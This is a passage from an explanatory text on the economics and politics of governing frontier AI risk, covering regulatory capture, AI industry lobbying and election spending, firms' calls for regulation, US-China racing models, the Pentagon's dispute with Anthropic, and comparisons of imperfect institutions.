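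The wording of some of these questions encourages cautious answers. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that led to mistakes, an option that makes speed sound unattractive. People may also want AI slowed for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. A government could respond to that worry with retraining schemes and do nothing about the catastrophic risk.

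Still, public enthusiasm for speed doesn't easily explain government inaction. If most voters want more regulation and don't get it, either they don't want it enough to change their votes or politicians have stronger reasons to listen to someone else. Polls count people without measuring how much each one cares. A politician who ignores a mild preference held by 70% of voters may lose very few of them, whereas the companies a new rule would bind care a great deal and can afford to lobby against it.

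## Do firms capture the rules that are meant to bind them?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can defeat a much larger one in politics. People who campaign for a policy bear the cost themselves but share the benefit with everyone who wanted it. In a large group, each member's share is so small that most people leave the work to others, but in a small group, one member's share may be worth more than the whole campaign costs.

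The invented trillion-dollar firm shows how much more a firm can have at stake in a rule than any one member of the public. Suppose a legislature proposes to make the firm buy the $10 billion of extra testing that would halve the risk of catastrophe. The rule would leave the firm $9.5 billion worse off and everyone else $24.5 billion better off. The firm would therefore pay up to $9.5 billion to stop it. The benefit to everyone else comes to only about $3 a person, so hardly anyone would write to a legislator to support the rule.

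The firm opposes the rule only because most of the harm would fall on other people. So if its lobbying succeeds, a market failure has caused a government failure. This is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favour the interests of an organised group, often the regulated industry.

A large group can still organise if a few members care enough to pay for everyone. Wealthy donors have done this for AI safety, though some of them also own shares in AI firms.

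### How can an industry gain from regulation?

The firm in this example wants no rule at all. But the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that it usually works for their benefit. A government can pay firms subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices.

Stigler pointed out that the board licensing American airlines had not admitted any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. The limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight short distances and so had the most to lose to trucks.

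Organised interests don't always win, however. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most of the established firms objected.

Competing for government favours also wastes resources. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that a monopoly does more harm to society than its high prices alone, because firms also spend money trying to obtain it. Anne Krueger named this rent-seeking in 1974. She estimated that the import licences Turkish businesses competed for were worth about 15% of the country's gross national product in 1968.

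Suppose n firms want a licence worth R, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of the total spent on lobbying. Each then does best by spending

R(n − 1) / n²

If the licence is worth $1 billion, two firms competing for it spend $250 million each. If ten firms compete, they spend $90 million each, and total spending rises from half the licence's value to 90% of it. A government that limited the number of frontier AI firms to calm the race would create licences worth far more than $1 billion.

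### Capture through information

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modeled how a firm can capture its regulator. In their model, a monopoly earns extra profit if the legislature can't tell that its costs are low. A regulatory agency sometimes finds proof that they are. The agency can't forge this proof but can hide it, so the firm has a reason to reward the agency for keeping it from the legislature.

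The legislature can pay the agency more to report its findings than the firm would pay to keep them secret. Or it can change the terms it offers the firm so that the firm gains less from secrecy.

An AI inspector could be in a similar position. Suppose she finds that a model can help people make weapons, and reporting this would delay its release and cost the firm $500 million. The firm could easily afford to offer her a well-paid job later, and a civil service bonus is unlikely to match it. The legislature could instead require strong safeguards on every model above a certain size, whatever the inspector finds. Firms would then have less to hide, but those with harmless models would pay for safeguards they didn't need.

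The information policymakers rely on can bias a rule even if nobody hides anything. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI often work for the dominant companies. An honest engineer may describe the risks her employer knows how to manage and overlook the others.

Firms may also have sincere allies. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, while the bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

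The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported alcohol bans on moral grounds, and the leading developers to the bootleggers who profited from them. It argues that strict rules would raise costs most for smaller firms, and that companies which don't exist yet can't lobby. It also thinks the leading developers have a strong motive to seek protection, because five or six companies have taken turns in the lead and another ten are close behind. But the campaigners could be right about the risk, and a rule that helps the leading firms might still prevent a catastrophe.

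### Who else would lobby an AI regulator?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, uses public choice theory to argue that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from both AI firms and the professions that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and journalists all do work that AI may do more cheaply. If one agency could block AI systems, each profession would know where to lobby.

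Ball's example is a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Such a rule might catch some errors, but it would also protect the profession's incomes and do little to prevent an epidemic or a loss of control. He thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly, and he fears a regulator would let them pass political choices off as technical ones.

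He is less worried that AI firms will use regulation to keep out competitors, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. But he accepts that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do.

The argument is strongest against a regulator with authority over AI in general. An agency that could act only on biological weapons and loss of control could do little for lawyers worried about their fees. Lawyers could lobby the legislature to widen the agency's powers, and officials who wanted bigger budgets, as in Niskanen's theory, might support them. Lawyers can also lobby existing legislatures and licensing boards, so avoiding a central regulator wouldn't remove the problem. Ball concedes that any regulation of almost any technology carries this risk, and proposes competing private regulators as a partial remedy.

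### What did people close to policymaking see?

Much lobbying happens in private, so researchers have to ask people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy specialists in Europe, including one in Britain. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

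Under a strict definition, capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy that harms the public interest. A government that neglects a risk because voters ignore it has failed without being captured.

The interviewers showed people a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
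|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Influence over academics, through funding or computing power | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to reveal | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviewees raised donations and gifts as important in only four interviews. Some interviewees feared that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one example of agenda-setting, would become the template for regulation. That may be useful if the template is good, but it lets the regulated company write the first draft of the rules.

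Most of the people interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, and the researchers knew or were referred to some participants, so the interviews are better evidence of how influence works than of how much of it there is.

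Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they described the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

### Fighting state laws

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI increased its reported spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These figures cover lobbying on all kinds of AI policy, so they don't show how much of it concerned rules about catastrophes.

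SB 1047, a California bill debated in 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

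The bill's cost threshold exempted almost all start-ups, though opponents often warned that the bill would hurt them. If the largest developers had wanted regulation that start-ups would struggle to afford, they might have asked for a lower threshold. Instead, most of them tried to stop the bill, as the people Wei and colleagues interviewed would have expected. This is only weak evidence against Stigler's theory, because a law that burdens large firms and exempts small ones does little to keep competitors out.

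The companies had more to gain in Washington, where one federal law could override, or pre-empt, the AI laws of every state. In 2025 large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though Amodei opposed the ban. The House of Representatives passed a bill containing it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A company that sells the same model everywhere has a good reason to prefer one federal rule to 50 state ones, so whether federal pre-emption amounts to capture depends on what replaces the state laws. Wei and colleagues list weak federal rules that displace state ones as an example of a captured outcome. Banning state laws without putting a federal rule in their place would constrain companies even less.

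### Money on both sides of the 2026 elections

After the Senate vote, AI investors and executives turned to elections. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a federal framework instead of state regulation (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want stricter rules. One of its groups, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

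NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In the clearest contest, a Democratic primary in New York in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, so money alone did not decide the race.

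The defeat also hurt the winning side. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman, who had already given $25 million that year, cancelled a second donation of the same size. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. By then voters had become hostile to AI and its data centres, so an AI company's support could embarrass a candidate.

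Even when their candidate wins, donors do not always get what they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Together the two networks spent at least $117 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Tullock wondered why firms spend so little on politics when governments can do so much for them. One answer is that donations buy access more reliably than they buy votes. Access is worth most to a group that wants to block a law. A federal bill must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto. Opponents therefore have a much easier task than supporters, as NDTV Profit notes.

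### Why would a firm ask to be regulated?

Some AI executives paid to resist regulation, but others asked for it. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release and a single US-led body to set standards and restrict dangerous models.

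They disagreed about how much power the government should have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to aircraft and asks for mandatory tests of models above a computing-power threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism.

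The other companies ask for less, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI wants an existing federal centre to become the main testing body but doesn't address whether the centre could halt a release. Google proposes that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects reviews before release. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license powerful models and the data centres that train them, which comes closest to the control of entry that Stigler described.

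Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his plan, as described in the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

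The second step could break American antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the companies need the government's help even for a voluntary agreement to slow down.

President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that sceptics answer with Stigler, who argued that industries seek regulation because they profit from it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the sceptics' case in detail, arguing that the rules would crush new companies that can't afford to comply and might also restrict the open models that compete with Anthropic's.

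### Advantage or escape?

The other explanation is that firms want a way out of the race. In the earlier two-firm game, both firms would do better if a law forced them both to be cautious, so even a firm that cared only about money would welcome the law.

A cartel works in much the same way. Its members all gain by restricting output together, but each is tempted to cheat, so they want somebody to enforce the agreement. Both explanations therefore predict that a firm will ask for a rule that binds everyone, refuse to slow down alone, and seek an exemption from antitrust law. These facts can't show which explanation is right, and neither can a rise in the firm's share price when the rule passes.

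The size of the companies a rule covers reveals more about why a firm supports it. Suppose a test costs $50 million per model. That is trivial to a firm expecting $20 billion from a release, but it wipes out the profit of a start-up expecting $50 million. If keeping the start-up out is worth $200 million to the large firm, the large firm gains $150 million by asking for the test. A firm seeking advantage would therefore want the rule to cover small developers, while one trying to escape a race would need it to cover only those who could reach the frontier. Amodei's proposal has a threshold, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies. Even with a high threshold, a rule would still protect established firms from a rival about to join them.

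Who chooses the inspector also matters. Of the five companies that Pielemeier and colleagues compared, Anthropic gave the most detail on keeping assessors independent, including assigning them at random. Yet The American Conservative reports that Anthropic itself hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to displease its client. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* raises a similar worry about OpenAI's preferred regulator, objecting that the regulator's parent agency runs a standards consortium to which virtually every AI company belongs.

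A firm that wants weak regulation would also ask for a federal law that stops states from going further. Anthropic opposes such pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei, in a follow-up essay, again described his principles for legislation as a minimum.

Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic has at least spent money backing candidates who want the stricter rules it asks for. OpenAI's position is harder to judge, because its president helped fund the opposing network while the company published plans for oversight.

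The best evidence of a firm's motives would come from a rule that hurt the firm requesting it. A company that wanted to escape a race would still support the rule after falling behind and would spend the time it gained on safety research, while one that wanted an advantage would look for exemptions and keep the savings. In June 2026, Amodei asked for a power to block releases. In the same month, the government restricted Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disputed the reason. The dispute is awkward for the company but not clearly inconsistent with Amodei's request, because he had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions.

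So far, Anthropic's requests fit the escape explanation better than the advantage one, mainly because of its positions on pre-emption and thresholds. OpenAI's and Google's proposals leave more room for a regulator that the industry could influence. But a firm can want both safety and an advantage, and one rule may provide both.

Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that warn of capture to avoid regulation altogether. A start-up investor who says a safety law favors the largest firms may be right, but he also profits if the law fails.

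## Do governments race as well?

A law that slowed every American AI firm equally could end the race between them, but it would not slow a firm in China. The American government would then have to worry about a foreign rival, and no higher authority could bind both countries. So moving control from firms to a government may only replace a race between firms with a race between countries. The outcome depends largely on whether the government regulates the firms, buys from them or builds frontier systems itself.

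### How much of the harm would a government count?

A government has much more reason to count harm to its own citizens than harm to foreigners. In the invented example, releasing a model earned $20 billion and created $50 billion of expected harm, of which the firm counted $1 billion. Suppose the US government decided instead, and a quarter of the harm would fall on Americans, roughly their share of the world economy. The government would count $12.5 billion of harm, far more than the firm did but less than the gain, so it would release the model. It would also refuse to spend $10 billion on testing that halved the risk, because the testing would prevent only $6.25 billion of expected harm to Americans.

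An alliance would count more of the harm. If its members stood to suffer half of it, they would count $25 billion and hold the model back.

Ignoring foreigners makes much less difference if the catastrophe is human extinction. At the usual value of a life, even a government that cared only about Americans would accept at most about a 6 in a million risk for a $20 billion gain. So if a government knowingly takes a serious risk of extinction, indifference to foreigners can't fully explain it, though fear of a rival might.

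### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection makes other states less safe, even if it has no plans to attack them. They arm in response, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI. A model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them, and a foreign government can't tell from the size of a data centre which its owner intends.

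A firm stands to lose money in an AI race, but a state may fear for its independence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might therefore tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states competing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe. The probability that it is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. An unsafe system causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

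first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a disaster hurts the state that waited as much as the one that deployed. It therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Each state wants to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe and a disaster costs each state 1,000. The first state to deploy expects −130 and the other expects −200. Each would rather deploy first than let the other do so, though both would get zero if neither deployed.

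Tan calls this the "suicide region", where the prize is large enough to make states rush but too small to justify the danger. With these numbers, it covers any prize worth between 12.5 and 262.5. If D, the loss from a disaster, rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the upper limit would rise to 2,512.5 and the lower one would stay the same. Even with D at 1,000, a planner who cared about both states would not deploy for a prize worth less than 512.5, because the planner would count the loss once for each state.

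In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the race to AGI. A state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. But a state is still exposed to its rival's mistakes if it refrains from deploying AGI.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, as does a firm that believes it is the safest developer. If the state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 100, on top of the 70 the state gains by going first anyway. The reduction is worth more the worse the disaster would be, so the officials who fear AI most could be the most eager to race.

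Tan also expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to do little to slow the race. It might convince both states that D is larger than they thought, but a larger D either doesn't affect the comparison or makes a state that distrusts its rival hurry more. A warning shot would help only if it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

These results depend on each state being certain that if it waits, the other will deploy. If the rival would deploy only with probability q, the average loss from waiting is 200q, and going first is better only if q is above 65%. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000, q would have to be above 96.5%. So a worse disaster does deter a state that isn't certain its rival will deploy. A warning shot could also help if it made each state believe that the other had become more cautious.

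Tan justifies the assumption by starting the model after the race has begun. He contrasts it with a RAND model of the choice states make before a race, in which cooperation can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. The models therefore differ more on whether it is too late to stop than on how great the danger is.

Tan's remedies would be hard to apply to states. One would require whoever deploys first to post collateral worth twice D, and to forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no state or firm could afford this for an existential disaster. No existing authority could collect it from a superpower, either.

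The other remedy is to share the prize, but the loser in the example would have to receive about 49% of it. A winner with overwhelming military power would have little reason to keep a promise to share. Inspections could calm both sides while AGI was still far off, but a state that learned its rival was about to deploy AGI might rush out an unsafe system first.

### Would a state want to win?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing support cooperation. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this.

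But a rival government would understand this too, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, even at the risk of nuclear war. A decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap in ability, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. Such a leap leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Finally, the few people who controlled a system that could defeat a foreign army could also overpower their own country's legislature and courts.

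Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a stag hunt, like the one some writers see between firms. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so inspections could be far from perfect and still provide enough assurance.

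However, the payoff chosen for racing alone is low, at 2. If it were 9, each state would have to be more than 50% sure that the other wouldn't race before holding back itself. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear can still lead a government to build superintelligence. In their own example, a government thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. The government builds it anyway, because it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as human extinction.

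That ranking can change whether a government races. If a Chinese system would also carry a 10% risk of loss of control, a government that thought Chinese domination less than about 44% as bad as extinction would hold back. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in its own model, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. But it notes that correcting the mistake can also make racing more tempting, because losing the race is no longer the worst outcome.

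*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Any such agreement would need inspections that prove compliance without exposing military secrets, which is so hard that it helps explain why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would need the very largest data centres, though they accept that this would become harder if training needed less computing power. Companies also train commercial models in very large data centres, so an inspector might struggle to distinguish a superintelligence project from a commercial one.

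### A state that regulates

A government that only regulates AI can race by leaving its own firms alone or by slowing foreign ones. The United States has done some of both, while talking to China about safety.

On 25 September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, which CBS News covered in *Trump and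 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump ruled out slowing AI down.

In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

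On the same day, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation or anything else that could control or restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He also said that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management.

A new American rule also took effect that day. It requires licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres there. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China threatened countermeasures, and neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips.

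Denying a rival chips could make the race safer, because a government with a long lead has time to wait. In Tan's model, a leader that is sure its rival can't deploy soon no longer worries about being second, so it weighs the danger without that pressure. But a long lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. The security dilemma also applies again here, because the rival may see the restrictions as preparation for domination and respond by building its own chip industry or taking more risks with the chips it has.

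So far, the two governments have cooperated in ways that do little to slow them down. The incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, and better testing could make both countries' systems safer. But neither government has publicly agreed to limit training or to let the other inspect its data centres, so each still has to guess what the other will do.

This fits the theory that governments race, but it doesn't prove that rivalry makes them reluctant to regulate. A president may oppose rules because he wants economic growth or because donors lobby him, and firms may warn about China because they want to avoid regulation.

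### A state that buys

As a customer, a government can also affect how careful firms are. Armed forces could refuse to buy any system that has not passed strict tests. But they also want systems that do what commanders ask, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove limits one supplier had set.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" of the models, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them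 in Pentagon work.

Two federal courts reached different results because they applied different laws. In August a court in California set aside a parallel designation, ruling that the law behind it covered sabotage by an adversary but not a company's good-faith enforcement of its contract. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the March decision by two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

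The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that it could not rely on a system whose maker might block a lawful military task, and voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives. But it could have met this concern by choosing another supplier. It went further and blacklisted Anthropic, and the California court found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

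The dispute is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because the two limits concerned surveillance and weapons rather than epidemics or loss of control. But it shows that a government customer may penalise a supplier for keeping a safeguard. The contract was worth only about 1% of one quarter's revenue for Anthropic, but a smaller company that depended on military sales could hardly afford to refuse.

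Less than four months after the blacklisting, the same government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models because of a weakness in their safeguards. So it objected both to safeguards that limited its own use of AI and to weak safeguards that could help others misuse it. This is how a state in a security dilemma would behave, though two decisions about one company are a small sample.

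### A state that builds

In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Companies were still building the frontier systems at the end of 2026.

One argument for a government project is that it could combine rival companies' work and so end the race between them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) goes further and describes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. The partnership would train frontier systems at heavily guarded sites, starting with a pilot and eventually absorbing the remaining projects. Only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips, under the supervision of an international agency.

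Belfield argues that this partnership could be safer and less adversarial than a project run by technology companies or a single state. It could plausibly be safer, since an alliance would have reason to consider harm to more people, and a project without shareholders would have less reason to hurry for profit. But China could see an American-led alliance that controlled the supply of chips as a bigger threat than a few competing firms. Belfield's plan ends with agreements with adversaries, and he expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. If China acts before then, the alliance may face the race it was meant to prevent.

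A government that builds frontier AI must also check its own work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should start such a project, but recommends ways to make one safer. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. The project would also keep the option of abandoning the attempt to build AGI quickly if evidence showed that it was unsafe.

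That option would be hard to use. The project's head would lose budget and prestige by stopping, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to learn of a danger. A president who believed China was close behind could press Congress to overrule the board. A cautious public project could lower the risk by beating a reckless firm, but the Commission asked Congress for a project meant to race.

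## How can two imperfect institutions be compared?

A government AI project could lower the risk of catastrophe if it put safety first, or raise it if its leaders mainly wanted to win a race. Firms, too, may be more or less careful than their incentives suggest. Deciding who should hold the risk requires comparing what governments and firms would probably do in practice, which economists have often not done.

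### Demsetz's three fallacies

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, partly because invention is risky. He concluded that, for the best allocation of resources, the government or some other body not run for profit would have to pay for research. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz objected that Arrow had shown a fault in private markets without showing that the alternative would do better.

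Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach", and most economists now call it the nirvana fallacy. People who commit it compare a real institution with an ideal one and conclude from any difference that the real one is inefficient. Demsetz wanted them to compare real institutions with each other. But in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he accepts an ideal as a yardstick if every practical alternative is measured against it.

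He thought the nirvana approach led to three specific mistakes. One is to believe that the grass is always greener on the other side. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and then awards the prize to the other. People on either side of the AI regulation debate can make this mistake.

The "free lunch" fallacy is forgetting that improvements cost something. Arrow noted that inventors lacked a full market in contracts that pay out if a particular event occurs, so they couldn't pass their risks on to people more willing to bear them. Demsetz replied that such markets are expensive to create, and that doing without them isn't inefficient if they would cost more than they are worth. Similarly, mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much.

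The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and calls the missing contracts a market success. That reasoning doesn't apply to catastrophes. No AI firm has a contract with the 8 billion people it puts at risk, because bargaining with them all would cost too much, but a law might make the firm as careful as such contracts would, at a much lower cost.

The last mistake is to assume that people could be different. Arrow thought insurance markets fall short partly because insured people take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Demsetz treated this as an ordinary cost, like employees slacking when nobody is watching. He added that government employees can dislike risk as much as private ones do, and that governments also fear political risk. He thought a better postal service was possible and worthwhile, but politicians avoided changes that might put postal workers out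 of work. An AI policy makes the same mistake if it works only when executives are selfless or inspectors are heroic.

Ronald Coase complained in 1964 that economists had a category for "market failure" but none for "government failure". He wrote that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

*Re-thinking market failure in the light of the imperfect state* (Fabella and Fabella, 2016) traces the warning further back, to Sidgwick, whom Wolf quotes, and then to Pigou, who is better known for proposing taxes on harmful activities. In 1912 Pigou cautioned against comparing real markets with "the best adjustments that economists in their studies can imagine". He later listed what to check about a government before giving it a task, including whether its officials are competent and can resist bribery, powerful interests and ill-informed opinion. He asked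 these questions about a particular country at a particular time, so a regulator that would work in London might fail in Washington, or work there only ten years later.

### Can anyone put the better alternative in place?

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) turns these warnings into a test he calls remediableness. An existing arrangement is presumed efficient unless someone can describe a better, feasible alternative whose expected gain exceeds the cost of making the change. The test applies to both public and private institutions.

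Williamson's test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change. Firms now do most of the jobs involved in holding frontier AI risk, so they would keep those jobs by default. If a government had built the first frontier systems, the same test would favor the government. The burden of proof matters more than usual for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can estimate the expected gain from preventing it with much confidence.

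The presumption can be overturned if the obstacle to a better arrangement is unfair. Williamson's examples include predatory behaviour by a firm and political obstacles that discriminate unfairly. Suppose a testing law would produce a large net gain, but the firms it would bind persuade the legislature to reject it. Under the test, the result of this regulatory capture is presumed efficient if the firms' influence counts as ordinary politics, but not if it counts as unfair. Williamson's examples don't settle which it is, and people who disagree about AI regulation are likely to disagree about this too.

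Fabella and Fabella call it a "proto-failure" when a market does worse than it technically could. They call it a market failure only if the existing government could correct it with a net gain. A reckless AI firm would then be a market failure in a country with a good regulator but not in one with a bad regulator, though it would be just as dangerous in both. The usual definition is more convenient here because it keeps the harm separate from the question of who can reduce it.

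### Who can take part?

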